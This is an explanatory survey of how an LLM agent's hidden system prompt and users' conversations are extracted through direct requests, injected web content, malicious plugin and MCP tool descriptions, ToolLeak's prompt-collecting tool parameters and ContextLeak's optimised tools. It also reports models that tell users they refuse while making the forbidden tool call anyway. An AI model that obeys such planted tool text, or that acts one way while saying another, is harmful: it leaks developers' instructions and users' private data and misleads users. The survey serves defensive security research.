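# Extracting an LLM Agent's Hidden Instructions Through Plugins, Tools and Manipulated Context

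## What an agent's hidden instructions are and how outside text reaches them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a continuation. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, looking up an order or running code. Developers steer agents largely in plain language. Before the user types anything, the developer gives the model a block of instructions called the system prompt, which the user normally does not see. Prompt extraction means recovering all or a substantial part of the system prompt without authorisation to read it.

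The simplest way to try to extract an agent's hidden instructions is to ask for them in the chat. Attackers can also use other routes, because an agent reads text that neither its developer nor its user wrote and can send text outside the chat.

### What a system prompt holds

A system prompt typically gives the model a role, such as support assistant for a particular shop, followed by rules. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists safety policies, the output format and constraints on tool use among the usual contents. An outsider who obtains the prompt learns how the product works and which restrictions a later attack would have to get around.

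Some developers also leave passwords in the system prompt. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) report in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, warns against using it to store database credentials or API keys (codes that programs use to identify themselves to each other). OWASP also advises against treating the prompt as a secret at all. Many system prompts are already public. Serpa and colleagues point to repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub where outsiders have collected those of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, including the parts that connect each product to its tools.

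### How the harness builds the context

Suppose a bicycle-hire shop runs a support agent with two tools, which are functions the model can call. The shop wrote the tool that looks up bookings, and the other comes from an outside weather company. A customer wants to know whether it will rain in Utrecht on Saturday and whether they can still cancel for free.

The harness is the software around the model, which runs the tools and enforces permissions. It also builds the context, meaning all the text that the model reads when it produces its next output. By the time the customer gets an answer, the context holds these pieces:

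| Piece of text | Who wrote it | In the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop | Role; cancellation rules; permission to offer complaining customers up to 20% off, and an order not to tell customers about it |
| Description of the booking tool | The shop | Finds a booking; needs a booking number |
| Description of the weather tool | The weather company | Gives a forecast; needs a place and a date |
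| User's message | The customer | The question about rain and cancellation |
| Call to the weather tool | The model | Place: Utrecht; date: Saturday |
| Tool return | The weather company's server | Rain from noon |

The harness joins the top four pieces end to end and passes them to the model. The model outputs a call to the weather tool, with a place and a date filled in. These values are the tool arguments, which the model writes itself, guided by the tool description. The harness sends them to the weather company's server, adds the answer (the tool return) to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the whole sequence. This time the model writes its reply to the customer.

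The system prompt is present on both passes. When the model fills in the place field, the 20% rule appears earlier in the same text, and unless the harness checks the argument, the model could write the rule into the field as easily as it writes "Utrecht". The weather company has written two of the six pieces without taking part in the conversation.

### Why the model has no firm line between instructions and data

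Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database program handles a command and a customer's name separately, so the name will not run as a command even if it is written like one. An LLM receives instructions and data in a single stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes. The harness labels each piece as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but as Serpa and colleagues explain, these labels are conventions within that stream. The model has to learn from training which labels mark text it should obey.

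Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text from tools and documents. Serpa and colleagues trace the idea to Wallace and colleagues (2024), who found that models often gave the same priority to a developer's text and a stranger's text. Training on examples with conflicting instructions made the models more robust, but they still received all text through the same input. Ye and colleagues (2026), whom Serpa and colleagues also cite, attribute prompt injection to role confusion, in which a model infers where a text comes from by how it sounds and gives too little weight to its label. If that is right, an outsider who writes like a developer can gain some of the developer's authority.

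Computer security has an older name for the resulting weakness, the "confused deputy" problem. An outsider tricks a program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) applies the term to LLM applications on the grounds that the model resolves conflicts between instructions by learned rules of thumb, with no hard constraint to back them up. In the bicycle shop, the weather company cannot read the discount rule, but the agent that fills in the company's form can.

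Ranking instructions helps only when two of them visibly conflict. Serpa and colleagues note that a model can reveal a secret by complying with a request that looks harmless. The shop told its agent not to mention the discount to customers, but a tool field that calls for "background to this request" does not openly contradict that order.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the user's message. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The distinction depends on the channel, so even an injection heavily disguised as a story or a translation exercise is direct if it arrives in the user's message.

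Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, gave early research the terms "goal hijacking", where the attacker changes the model's task, and "prompt leaking", where the attacker gets the model to print its instructions. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, credits the idea of prompt injection to them as well as to Branch and colleagues (2022) and Goodside (2022). Perez and Ribeiro tested 35 application prompts on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed model. Hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts. Leaking succeeded in 2.9% of attempts when they simply told the model to print its prompt, and in up to 23.6% when they presented the same demand as a spell-checking task. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but attackers still disguise extraction as an ordinary task.

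In all this work the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered attackers who were not the user and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. Applications had begun to fetch web pages and documents for the model, so an attacker could write instructions into a page and wait for somebody else's model to retrieve it. In their tests Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, could follow instructions on a web page the user had open, even when the user could not see the text. They also described delivering the text through emails that an assistant processes automatically, code in public repositories, or a passage that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into the chat. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so there is less to notice on the first page.

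Greshake and colleagues were mostly concerned with harm to users, such as stolen data and fraud. Attackers can use the same channel to extract the system prompt, because the prompt sits in the context next to whatever the agent has just fetched.

### Tools written by third parties

Text on a web page reaches the model only if the agent retrieves the page. A tool's author can reach the model more reliably, because the tool's description enters the context as soon as someone enables the tool.

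OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. A plugin is a tool or bundle of tools supplied by a third party. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner) examined 268 of them in June and July of that year. Each plugin came with a file containing two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. When a user enabled a plugin, ChatGPT loaded the model's description into the context, along with a list of the plugin's functions and their required inputs. The model then decided when to call the plugin and what to send it. The plugin ran on its developer's server, so the developer could change its behaviour after OpenAI had reviewed it.

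Two of their cases show what that arrangement allowed. PDF Exporter turned a conversation into a PDF file, so ChatGPT wrote the whole conversation into the tool's input, including a server password that the researchers had typed earlier while using a different plugin. AMZPRO helped merchants write product descriptions for Amazon, and the plugin's own description contained an instruction to always reply in English. With AMZPRO enabled, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin.

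Neither plugin took a system prompt, and Iqbal and colleagues note that such behaviour may come from bugs or careless design. When they reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. Iqbal and colleagues disputed this, and OpenAI's position is hard to accept, at least for agents whose instructions are meant to stay hidden. PDF Exporter received everything the user had said because the model treated it as input the tool needed, and AMZPRO's developer changed the model's behaviour in conversations that had nothing to do with Amazon. A hostile developer could have obtained users' messages and changed the model's behaviour in the same ways.

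OpenAI has since replaced plugins, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call external tools, uses the same design. While running, an agent that connects to an MCP server requests a list of its tools. The server returns their names, descriptions and parameters, and the harness adds these to the prompt. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security blog, shows that a tool's description can change the model's behavior even if the tool is never called. The blogger added a line to the description of a harmless tool that supplies a message of the day, and Claude, Anthropic's model, told a joke instead of calling the tool. Claude's desktop application asked the user's permission before each call to an outside tool, but because Claude made no call, the user was not asked. In another test, the blogger wrote the extra instructions in invisible characters,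 and Claude still followed them although a user inspecting the description would have seen nothing unusual.

Any tool system of this kind, not just the protocol, lets a tool's author put text in the model's context, because the model must read a tool's description before it can use the tool.

### The direct request as a baseline

Unlike these routes, a direct request attempts extraction in the user's own message to the model. Nayan and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit requests. An explicit request names the system prompt or the hidden rules and tells the model to print them. An implicit request might have the model repeat or complete a text in which its instructions would naturally appear, or explain its behaviour in so much detail that it has to quote them.

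Current models often refuse a direct request for their hidden instructions because it arrives in a single user message, which hierarchy training ranks below the system prompt, and because the developer may have used that prompt to tell the model to keep it private. A filter on incoming messages can also catch the request. Earlier models complied more readily. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) summarises 2023 experiments in which Zhang and Ippolito used a fixed list of five handwritten requests and had success rates above 60% on every model they tested, including GPT-4.

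Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers configure with their own instructions and publish in OpenAI's store. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) took a random sample from a catalogue of 349,000 and tested the 14,904 sampled GPTs that were still available. An automated script sent each one the same single request for the text above the user's message. The survey found 92.2% of them vulnerable, a figure that writers on the subject now tend to quote. Because the instructions are most of what distinguishes one custom GPT from another, a successful request may be enough to clone the product.

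The leak rate is 92.20% in the abstract but 92.90% in the body of the paper. Ogundoyin and colleagues' category counts add up to 4,318 leaks among roughly 4,650 GPTs, which matches the 92.90% but covers less than a third of the 14,904 GPTs. This is partly because they considered only 200 GPTs listed under "Other" and 200 with no category. They also scored each GPT from its reply alone and describe no comparison with the developer's actual instructions, so plausible but invented instructions could have counted as a leak. Still, the broad finding is probably sound, since an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which they cite, found nearly 90% of GPTs open to the same kind of leak.

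This finding concerns lightly guarded products on older models. The GPTs dated from November 2023 to January 2024. Ogundoyin and colleagues asked those that had failed all seven of their attacks, and the few that had withstood all seven, which model they ran on. Every GPT that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo, so the researchers infer that the resistant ones were protected by instructions their creators had added. Eight of OpenAI's base models, tested without customisation, did not leak when given the same request. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the request quoted an opening phrase suited to custom GPTs and may have fitted the base models badly.

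Refusing one plain request is weak evidence that a model can keep its instructions secret. Serpa and colleagues hid a random 16-character code in a system prompt and ordered each model to protect it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code through the user's message. They worked through 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers, and obtained the code from 296. They discarded 17 others and had not finished with the remaining 50. More than half of the successful attempts involved switching to a language other than English. The result shows that a determined user can get past an explicit order of secrecy on most of the models that developers can rent today. It doesn't measure how often these models leak, because one success was enough for a model to count, and a short code is not a whole system prompt.

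### Where the text enters and where it comes out

Cases of prompt extraction differ in where the attacker's text enters the context and where the leaked text comes out. Any place where the attacker can read the leaked text, such as a chat reply, a tool argument or a web request, is called a sink.

A customer of the bicycle shop who asks the agent directly types the question and reads the discount rule in the same chat. The weather company would put its request in its tool's description or output and collect the rule from the arguments the agent sends to its server, while the customer's chat showed only a forecast. An attacker who had planted instructions on a cycling website could see neither the chat nor the weather company's server, so they would need the agent to send the text out, for instance by requesting a web address they control.

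A defence that checks one input channel may miss attacks that arrive through others. Nayan and colleagues built a detector that scans every user message before it reaches the model, and it caught nearly all the extraction attempts in their tests. Their threat model excludes attacks that arrive only through retrieved documents or tools, because those never pass through the detector.

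## Tool parameters that collect the system prompt

A tool's author decides what information the model must supply when calling the tool. The weather company in the bicycle shop example asks for a place and a date, and could add a third field for the agent's instructions. In 2025, two groups of researchers tried fields of this kind and found that many models filled them in. One group, at a security company, published short demonstrations. The other, at universities in Hong Kong and Shanghai, tested six coding agents and suggested that this happens because models refuse less when they fill in a form than when they answer in chat.

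### HiddenLayer's addition tool

The security company HiddenLayer published its first demonstration on 15 May 2025. *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025) describes a tool that adds two numbers, connected to Claude's desktop application running Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tool's definition listed the two numbers as parameters, plus a third that its code never used. Pearcy named the third parameter after the information the test was meant to obtain, in this case the system prompt.

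The application loaded the definition into the context, as it does for every tool. When the user asked for a sum, Claude chose the addition tool and filled in the two numbers from the user's question. Claude had only the extra field's name to indicate what belonged there, and it copied in the system prompt from the context. The application passed all three values to the tool, which still returned the sum.

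The tool was described only as adding two numbers, and the attacker added nothing to the context except a label on a field. Pearcy contrasts this description with earlier work in which the security firm Trail of Bits manipulated a tool's description to obtain the conversation.

Pearcy used other labels to obtain the conversation so far, Claude's reasoning, the name of the model, and the inputs and outputs of earlier calls to any tool in the session. One label produced a list of all the tools available to Claude, including those on other companies' servers. Finding labels that worked took some trial and error. Claude did not always respond in the same way, and Pearcy gives no success rate.

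Pearcy checked the recovered system prompt against Claude prompts that were already public. The texts were very similar, but the recovered one contained unpublished passages, for example on the 2024 US presidential election. Those passages could be from a newer version of the prompt or could be hallucinations, and a comparison with older versions can't determine which.

Pearcy also had the tool send what it collected to an outside server in one ordinary web request. A tool hosted on its author's own server would not need this step, because the author receives the arguments anyway.

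### The same trick without a tool

Two weeks later, HiddenLayer tried the idea on models from other companies. In *Beyond MCP*, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025) typed the definition of a made-up function into the user's message, instead of building a working tool as before. They gave the function a parameter for the system prompt and told the model to call it. The attack was therefore a direct request for the system prompt, although it looked like code.

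Part of the test used a system prompt written for an imaginary bank's assistant, which had one real function for checking a customer's balance. OpenAI's GPT-4o responded with a correctly formatted call to the made-up function. The field for the system prompt contained the bank's prompt and the definition of the balance function, which OpenAI's software had added to the prompt. GPT-4o did not try to run the call, so the text appeared in its reply. DeepSeek-V3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models leaked the same material and also tried to run the function.

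McCauley and colleagues wrote the bank's prompt themselves, so they could recognise it when it came back. But the prompt did not ask the assistant to keep anything secret, so repeating it broke no rule, and the test can't show that the form overcame a refusal.

McCauley and colleagues then tried finished products, and got what they took to be the built-in prompts from Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's application, GPT-4o and o4-mini in ChatGPT, and the coding agent Cursor with four different models. They report no comparison with the originals, and they don't say how many attempts failed or whether a plain request would have worked as well.

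HiddenLayer sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in making the weakness look serious. McCauley and colleagues write that their results prove the weakness affects production systems "at scale", but a handful of successful examples is weak evidence for that claim. The vendors have since replaced all of these models with newer ones, and neither HiddenLayer post includes a retest on a 2026 model.

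Independent researchers have confirmed one part of the finding, that models readily fill in fields unrelated to the task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, gave ten models ordinary tools with one surplus parameter that asked for the model's name. On average, the models supplied it in 76.5% of attempts, the highest success rate of any attack in the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so least often, at 36.25%, while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 93.75% and GPT-5 98.75%. However, a model's name is seldom confidential, so these figures are little evidence of whether the same models would write down something they had been told to protect.

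### How ToolLeak moves the prompt to the tool

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied the method systematically in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* and called it ToolLeak. They studied six agents that read, edit and run code in a programmer's project and accept outside tools through MCP: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae.

Their model of an agent has three parts, written (L, T, Σ). L is the language model, T is the set of built-in and external tools, and Σ is the context. Σ includes every tool's description, arguments and return value. It also contains a sensitive portion, C, which includes the system prompt and the definitions of the built-in tools.

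By design, neither users nor tools have access to Σ. The model does have access, however, and it also writes the arguments. If an attacker's tool has a field that calls for something in C, the hidden text can leave by this path:

C → arguments → attacker's tool

Xie and colleagues count both exact copies and paraphrases of the hidden text as leaks. They think a leak is likely when the tool's description makes it seem that the tool needs this text to work.

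Such a definition is hard to recognise as an attack because it contains no order to ignore earlier instructions. Xie and colleagues ran their tool description through two detectors. The first measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict, on the theory that attack text often looks odd. The description scored 18.78, well below the average for legitimate MCP tools. The second detector, a small model that Meta trained to recognise prompt injection, classed the description as harmless. They tested only one description, but the result fits the attack's design, since a request for a field value looks much the same whatever the field is for.

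### The attacker is the user

In ToolLeak, the attacker is a user who extracts the prompt from a copy of the agent on their own machine, so they don't need to trick anyone into installing the tool. They register the tool, send the agent a query that makes it call the tool, and read what the model wrote in the field. Many agents show a call's arguments on screen before or while the call runs, and the attacker can also read them in the request that reaches their server.

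The attack harms the agent's developer. Xie and colleagues assume that a product such as Cursor gives every customer the same internal instructions, so a prompt taken from one installation matches the others. This is reasonable for the instructions the developer writes, but not for any that a company or programmer has added to their own copy.

A recovered prompt can help an attacker target other people. In the second phase of their study, Xie and colleagues used the leaked prompts to tailor malicious tools that made the agents run the attacker's commands. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with that study, found that a related attack on simulated agents succeeded in 70% of cases on average with the internal prompt and in 20% without it.

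### Five conditions for the leak

Xie and colleagues list five conditions that must all hold:

1. The hidden text is in the context when the model writes the arguments.
2. The agent has a connection to a tool whose description the attacker controls.
3. The tool has at least one required field that can hold useful text.
4. The attacker can see the completed arguments.
5. Nothing between the model and the tool reliably removes the hidden text.

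The weather company could meet all of them. But if the shop's harness accepted only names from a fixed list of Dutch towns in the place field, and allowed no other text fields, the agent could not put the discount rule in a call to the weather tool. A customer of the shop could not use ToolLeak, because only the shop can add tools to its agent. Cursor's customers choose their own tools, so ordinary users can add a hostile tool themselves.

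The list of conditions follows from how tool calls work. Xie and colleagues did not test it by removing the conditions one at a time. The word "required" may be too strict, since a model could also fill in an optional field. The conditions apply only to ToolLeak. McCauley and colleagues connected no tool of their own and got the bank's prompt when GPT-4o printed the made-up function call in its chat reply.

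### Results on simulated agents

Most makers of coding agents do not disclose their system prompts, so researchers cannot compare an extracted prompt with the original. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the six products by taking their leaked prompts from a public GitHub collection and giving them to five models: Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The leaked prompts may be incomplete or out of date, but that hardly matters for this experiment because the simulated agents ran on exactly those texts.

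Xie and colleagues compared ToolLeak with nine older attacks, all of which put the request in the user's message. The simplest was a request for the model to repeat its prompt. Others were instructions to ignore its earlier instructions or to print the beginning of its context, and several combined such requests. The most elaborate, PLeak, searches for text that makes a model on the attacker's computer repeat its prompt, then sends that text to the target. They ran each attack ten times on every combination of agent and model and averaged the results.

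The evaluation used two measures, semantic similarity and extended edit distance. For semantic similarity, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A score of 1 is the closest possible match. Extended edit distance measures how much the wording of the two texts differs, so a lower score is better. The table compares ToolLeak with the older attack that did best on each measure.

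| Simulated agent | Similarity, best older attack | Similarity, ToolLeak | Edit distance, best older attack | Edit distance, ToolLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trae | 0.619 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.466 |
| Cursor | 0.665 | 0.949 | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Claude Code | 0.552 | 0.891 | 0.655 | 0.647 |
| Cline | 0.600 | 0.958 | 0.688 | 0.528 |
| Copilot | 0.617 | 0.898 | 0.920 | 0.512 |
| Windsurf | 0.691 | 0.923 | 0.737 | 0.509 |

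ToolLeak did better on every agent by both measures, but the results don't support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that it recovers nearly the entire prompt. A similarity score of 0.9 does not mean that nine tenths of the prompt came out, because even poor extractions score well above zero. The plain request scored between 0.55 and 0.67, even though the older attacks often produced only fragments or refusals. By edit distance, the recovered wording still differed considerably from the original, and on Claude Code ToolLeak was barely ahead of the best older attack.

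Xie and colleagues also read the outputs and found that those from ToolLeak consistently contained recognisable parts of a system prompt, such as the agent's role, safety rules and tool-use guidelines. Together, the results are good evidence that ToolLeak recovers much of a prompt's content, but weaker evidence that it recovers an exact copy.

### Results on the real products

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues ran the attacks on the actual products through their official interfaces. They tried each attack ten times on each of 25 agent-model pairs. For each attack, they kept only the attempt that produced the most text from the prompt.

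With no original prompts to consult, they devised a score called pseudo-recall. They split each attack's output into sentences, removed the punctuation and converted everything to lower case. Then they pooled the different sentences that all the attacks had recovered from that pair. An attack's score is its share of the pool:

pseudo-recall = sentences recovered by this attack ÷ different sentences recovered by all attacks together

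Suppose ToolLeak recovers 80 sentences and the other attacks recover 20 that it missed. The pool then holds 100 sentences, and ToolLeak scores 0.80. If the real prompt has 400 sentences, the score is still 0.80, because the 300 that no attack recovered do not count. If ToolLeak is the only attack to recover anything, it scores 1.00 no matter how little it recovers.

ToolLeak had the best score on 18 of the 25 pairs. With Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, it extracted something from every agent Xie and colleagues tested. No attack recovered anything on five pairs. On the other two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, requests in the chat recovered more than ToolLeak did.

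Many individual scores are at or close to 1.00, but this doesn't mean that ToolLeak found the complete prompt. In Claude Code, for example, all nine older attacks scored zero with both models, so ToolLeak would have scored 1.00 even if it had recovered only one sentence. Keeping the best of ten attempts also hides how often the attack failed. Pseudo-recall can't by itself separate genuine sentences from invented ones. Xie and colleagues looked for signs of invention in the recovered text and found none, and they advise using the score only to compare attacks. Compared this way, ToolLeak often worked on real products where nine well-known chat requests did not.

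Four of the five pairs that leaked nothing used GPT-5. Xie and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained the model not to output system text and that something was also cleaning the tool arguments. Training alone can't explain the results, because GPT-5 did leak in the real Cline, the one agent that connects to models with the user's own API credentials. It must also have leaked in the simulated Cursor. The five models averaged a similarity of 0.949 there, so GPT-5 scored at least 0.745 even if the other four scored the maximum of 1. The best older attack averaged 0.665 there. Yet GPT-5 leaked nothing in the real Cursor, so part of the protection probably came from the products or from the service that connected them to the model.

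Xie and colleagues later added models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only to the second phase of their study, and did not repeat the extraction experiment on them. They found that newer versions of Cursor and Claude Code at first show the model only the names of external tools, not their full descriptions. This could make ToolLeak harder to carry out. It may not stop a user who asks for the malicious tool by name, since the model must still learn which fields the tool requires before calling it.

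### Whether models refuse less when filling in a form

Xie and colleagues attribute their results to what they call a mode gap. Developers train models to refuse requests for the system prompt, but mostly using explicit requests made in chat. When a model fills in a tool's arguments, it appears to treat the task as routine and is less likely to refuse. A model could therefore refuse to reveal its prompt in chat but then write it into a tool's arguments.

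There is good evidence that a model that refuses to reveal its system prompt in chat may still reveal it in a tool call. The evidence that filling in tool parameters itself causes this difference is much weaker, and ToolLeak's experiments can't establish it.

Unlike the older attacks, ToolLeak puts its request in a tool definition instead of the user's message, words it differently, and collects the answer in an argument instead of the chat. Moving the request could matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues note that MCP software inserts tool names and descriptions into the system prompt. A model trained to rank the system prompt above the user may give a request placed there some of the developer's authority, whatever form the answer takes.

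Two of the simulated agents, Cline and Windsurf, make this alternative more plausible. For these, Xie and colleagues placed their request directly in the system prompt, and the models wrote their tool calls as part of their ordinary text output. ToolLeak worked about as well there as on the other four agents, so it doesn't depend on a separate output channel for tool calls. The request's form might still have made the difference, but so might its place in the system prompt. The made-up functions that McCauley and colleagues typed into the chat suggest that the form matters, since their text had only a user's authority. But without a plain request for comparison, nobody knows whether those models would have refused one.

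The older attacks were also weak baselines. One quotes an opening phrase from a ChatGPT prompt, which is a poor fit for Cursor or Cline, and none adapts to the model's replies. Serpa and colleagues used an AI agent that did adapt, and it got past most models through the user's message alone. Long prompts may also have made the older attacks less effective. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that extraction works less well as system prompts become longer and more structured, and coding agents have long, structured prompts. A stronger attack through the chat might have come much closer to matching ToolLeak.

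A fairer test puts the same request to the same model in both settings. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, using requests for harmful content. Their attack had models write the content into a function's arguments. It succeeded in 98% of cases with GPT-4o, 98% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 86% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they moved the attack to ordinary chat, those rates fell to 12%, 0% and 4%.

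These differences are large, but Wu and colleagues name several possible causes: a lack of safety training for function calls, settings that forced the model to call the function, and safety filters that did not check function arguments. Only the lack of training corresponds to the mode gap. The models are also two years old, and the requests were for harmful content rather than a system prompt.

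Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a similar comparison on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law in matching versions, with and without tools. They automatically checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected records or skipping an approval. Without tools, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. When given tools, they made forbidden calls for some of the requests they had refused, ranging from 10% of those requests for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

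The gap exists, but its size depends heavily on the model. On four of the five, fewer than a third of the requests refused in chat led to a forbidden call. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls broke a rule. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the versions with tools were worded differently because they named the tools, so they can't say how much of the gap came from having tools and how much from the phrasing.

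They then looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had linked a particular direction in a model's internal activity to refusal. The signal along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal made a forbidden call more likely. These results are consistent with tool use dampening refusal.

However, when Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in chat, they eliminated only 13% to 34% of the forbidden calls in four of the five models. They eliminated 90% in the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, but almost always because the model stopped calling tools altogether. A weaker tendency to refuse therefore seems to be only part of the explanation for most of these models.

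Models sometimes tell the user they won't do something while doing it through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports 219 such cases across six models, even with a system prompt that stressed safety. In some of these, the model may have made the call first and refused afterwards. If the call contained a secret prompt, the tool's owner would get the text either way.

Training can sometimes narrow the gap between a model's refusals in plain text and its behaviour in tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers trained models to refuse in plain text and then checked their tool calls. In three combinations of model and training method, the refusals carried over to the calls without disrupting the harmless behaviour that the researchers tested, but the same training did not transfer cleanly to every model.

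In two of the products that Xie and colleagues tested, chat requests even extracted more of the system prompt from Gemini 2.5 Pro than ToolLeak did. In Copilot, the best chat request reached a pseudo-recall of 0.87, while ToolLeak reached only 0.13. In Cursor, one of the chat attacks scored 0.78 and ToolLeak got nothing. Xie and colleagues attribute this to Gemini, which they think filters tool calls more strictly than chat replies. But ToolLeak scored 1.00 with the same model in Cline and 0.72 in Windsurf, so a filter built into the model can't explain the pattern. Whether a hidden prompt leaks more easily through tool parameters or through the chat seems to depend at least partly on which of the two the product's developers thought to protect.

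## Malicious tools written for agents their author cannot see

In ToolLeak, the attacker controls the agent as well as the tool. An attacker who wants context from a stranger's agent has to publish a tool and wait for someone to install it. They can't choose the user's questions or see which other tools the user has, and they learn nothing unless the agent calls the tool.

In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for this situation. Their attacker knows which agent product the victim uses and can run a copy of it, but doesn't need to know which model the victim's copy runs on. The researchers used the attack to collect users' messages, earlier conversation and lists of installed tools, but did not try it on system prompts.

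### Three conditions for a leak

Once a user has installed a malicious tool, Jia and colleagues need three things to happen:

1. The agent selects the tool for a task.
2. The agent passes its context to the tool as arguments.
3. The tool's code sends those arguments to the attacker.

Only a tool that runs on the user's computer needs extra code for the third step.

Earlier research on malicious tools mostly studied how a tool's name and description can make agents prefer it to its rivals, or what its code can do once it runs. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists installation, selection and malicious code as the conditions for a successful attack, and omits the arguments the agent passes to the tool. Those arguments hardly matter for much of what the paper covers, because a tool on the user's computer typically has the same access to files as the agent. It can read saved passwords,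 documents and notes from past sessions without any help from the model.

The current conversation is harder for a malicious tool to obtain. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes a design principle that the full conversation stays with the application running the agent, and a tool server receives only the information it needs. An attacker who wants more of the conversation has to get the model to write it into an argument of a tool call.

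Jia and colleagues describe ContextLeak as the first attack to use a tool's name and description both to get the tool selected and to make the agent disclose information. The claim is narrow, since *Les Dissonances* (2025) had already shown malicious tools collecting the results of earlier tool calls, such as a flight search, and ToolLeak had moved system prompts into tool arguments. ContextLeak's new contribution is a way to optimise a tool for selection and disclosure together, tested on users who played no part in the optimisation.

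### Practising on simulated users

The attacker can't experiment on the victims, so they test the tools on simulated users. Jia and colleagues created 800 of these from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks, covering ten subjects such as email, finance, medicine and travel. Each had a request, three earlier exchanges written by GPT-4o, and three to five ordinary tools.

Jia and colleagues had a small open-weight model, Qwen-3-8B, write names and descriptions for a malicious tool. An agent running on the same model then decided whether to call the tool and what to put in its arguments. The researchers scored each attempt and trained the tool-writing model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. They also gave the tool-writing model short summaries of what had worked and failed in earlier attempts.

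Training ran for 300 rounds with 512 candidate tools in each, or about 150,000 trials. The attacker runs these trials on their own copy of the agent, since so many would be conspicuous on other people's agents. The experiments needed only a single graphics processor. The victim encounters only the finished tool, whose description reads like ordinary documentation and contains no open demand for private information.

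### How much the tools collected

Jia and colleagues tested the finished tools on 200 new simulated users from the same ten subjects. They adapted eight older attacks to the task and compared ContextLeak with them; the table shows four. ToolHijacker and ToolTweak rewrite a tool's text until agents choose it more often. JudgeDeceiver searches for effective strings of text and needs access to the internals of the victim's model. Combined Attack inserts a few stock prompt-injection phrases.

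The selection rates cover all users, but the other figures cover only users whose agent selected the tool. "Match" measures how closely the wording of the arguments matches the original text, and 1 means identical. (Lower was better for the edit distances reported for ToolLeak.) "Names found" is the average share of the user's real tool names that appeared in the arguments.

| Attack | User's message: selected | Match | Conversation: selected | Match | Tool list: selected | Names found |
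|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextLeak | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 | 86% | 65% |
| ToolHijacker | 85% | 0.74 | 83% | 0.54 | 69% | 29% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 65% | 0.75 | 62% | 0.59 | 51% | 59% |
| Combined Attack | 14% | 0.84 | 15% | 0.57 | 11% | 39% |
| ToolTweak | 20% | 0.17 | 22% | 0.18 | 20% | 3% |

When the target was the user's message or the conversation, agents chose ToolHijacker's tools nearly as often as ContextLeak's but disclosed much less to them. Getting an agent to call a tool is evidently not enough to make it disclose its context.

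The near-perfect match for the user's message is the least impressive result, because many legitimate tools need the user's request to work. Even Combined Attack scored 0.84 on the rare occasions when an agent called its tool. The conversation and the tool list are better tests, and ContextLeak leads substantially there, though JudgeDeceiver came close on the share of tool names. The comparison also favours ContextLeak because most of the older attacks were built for other purposes.

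### Unfamiliar users and other models

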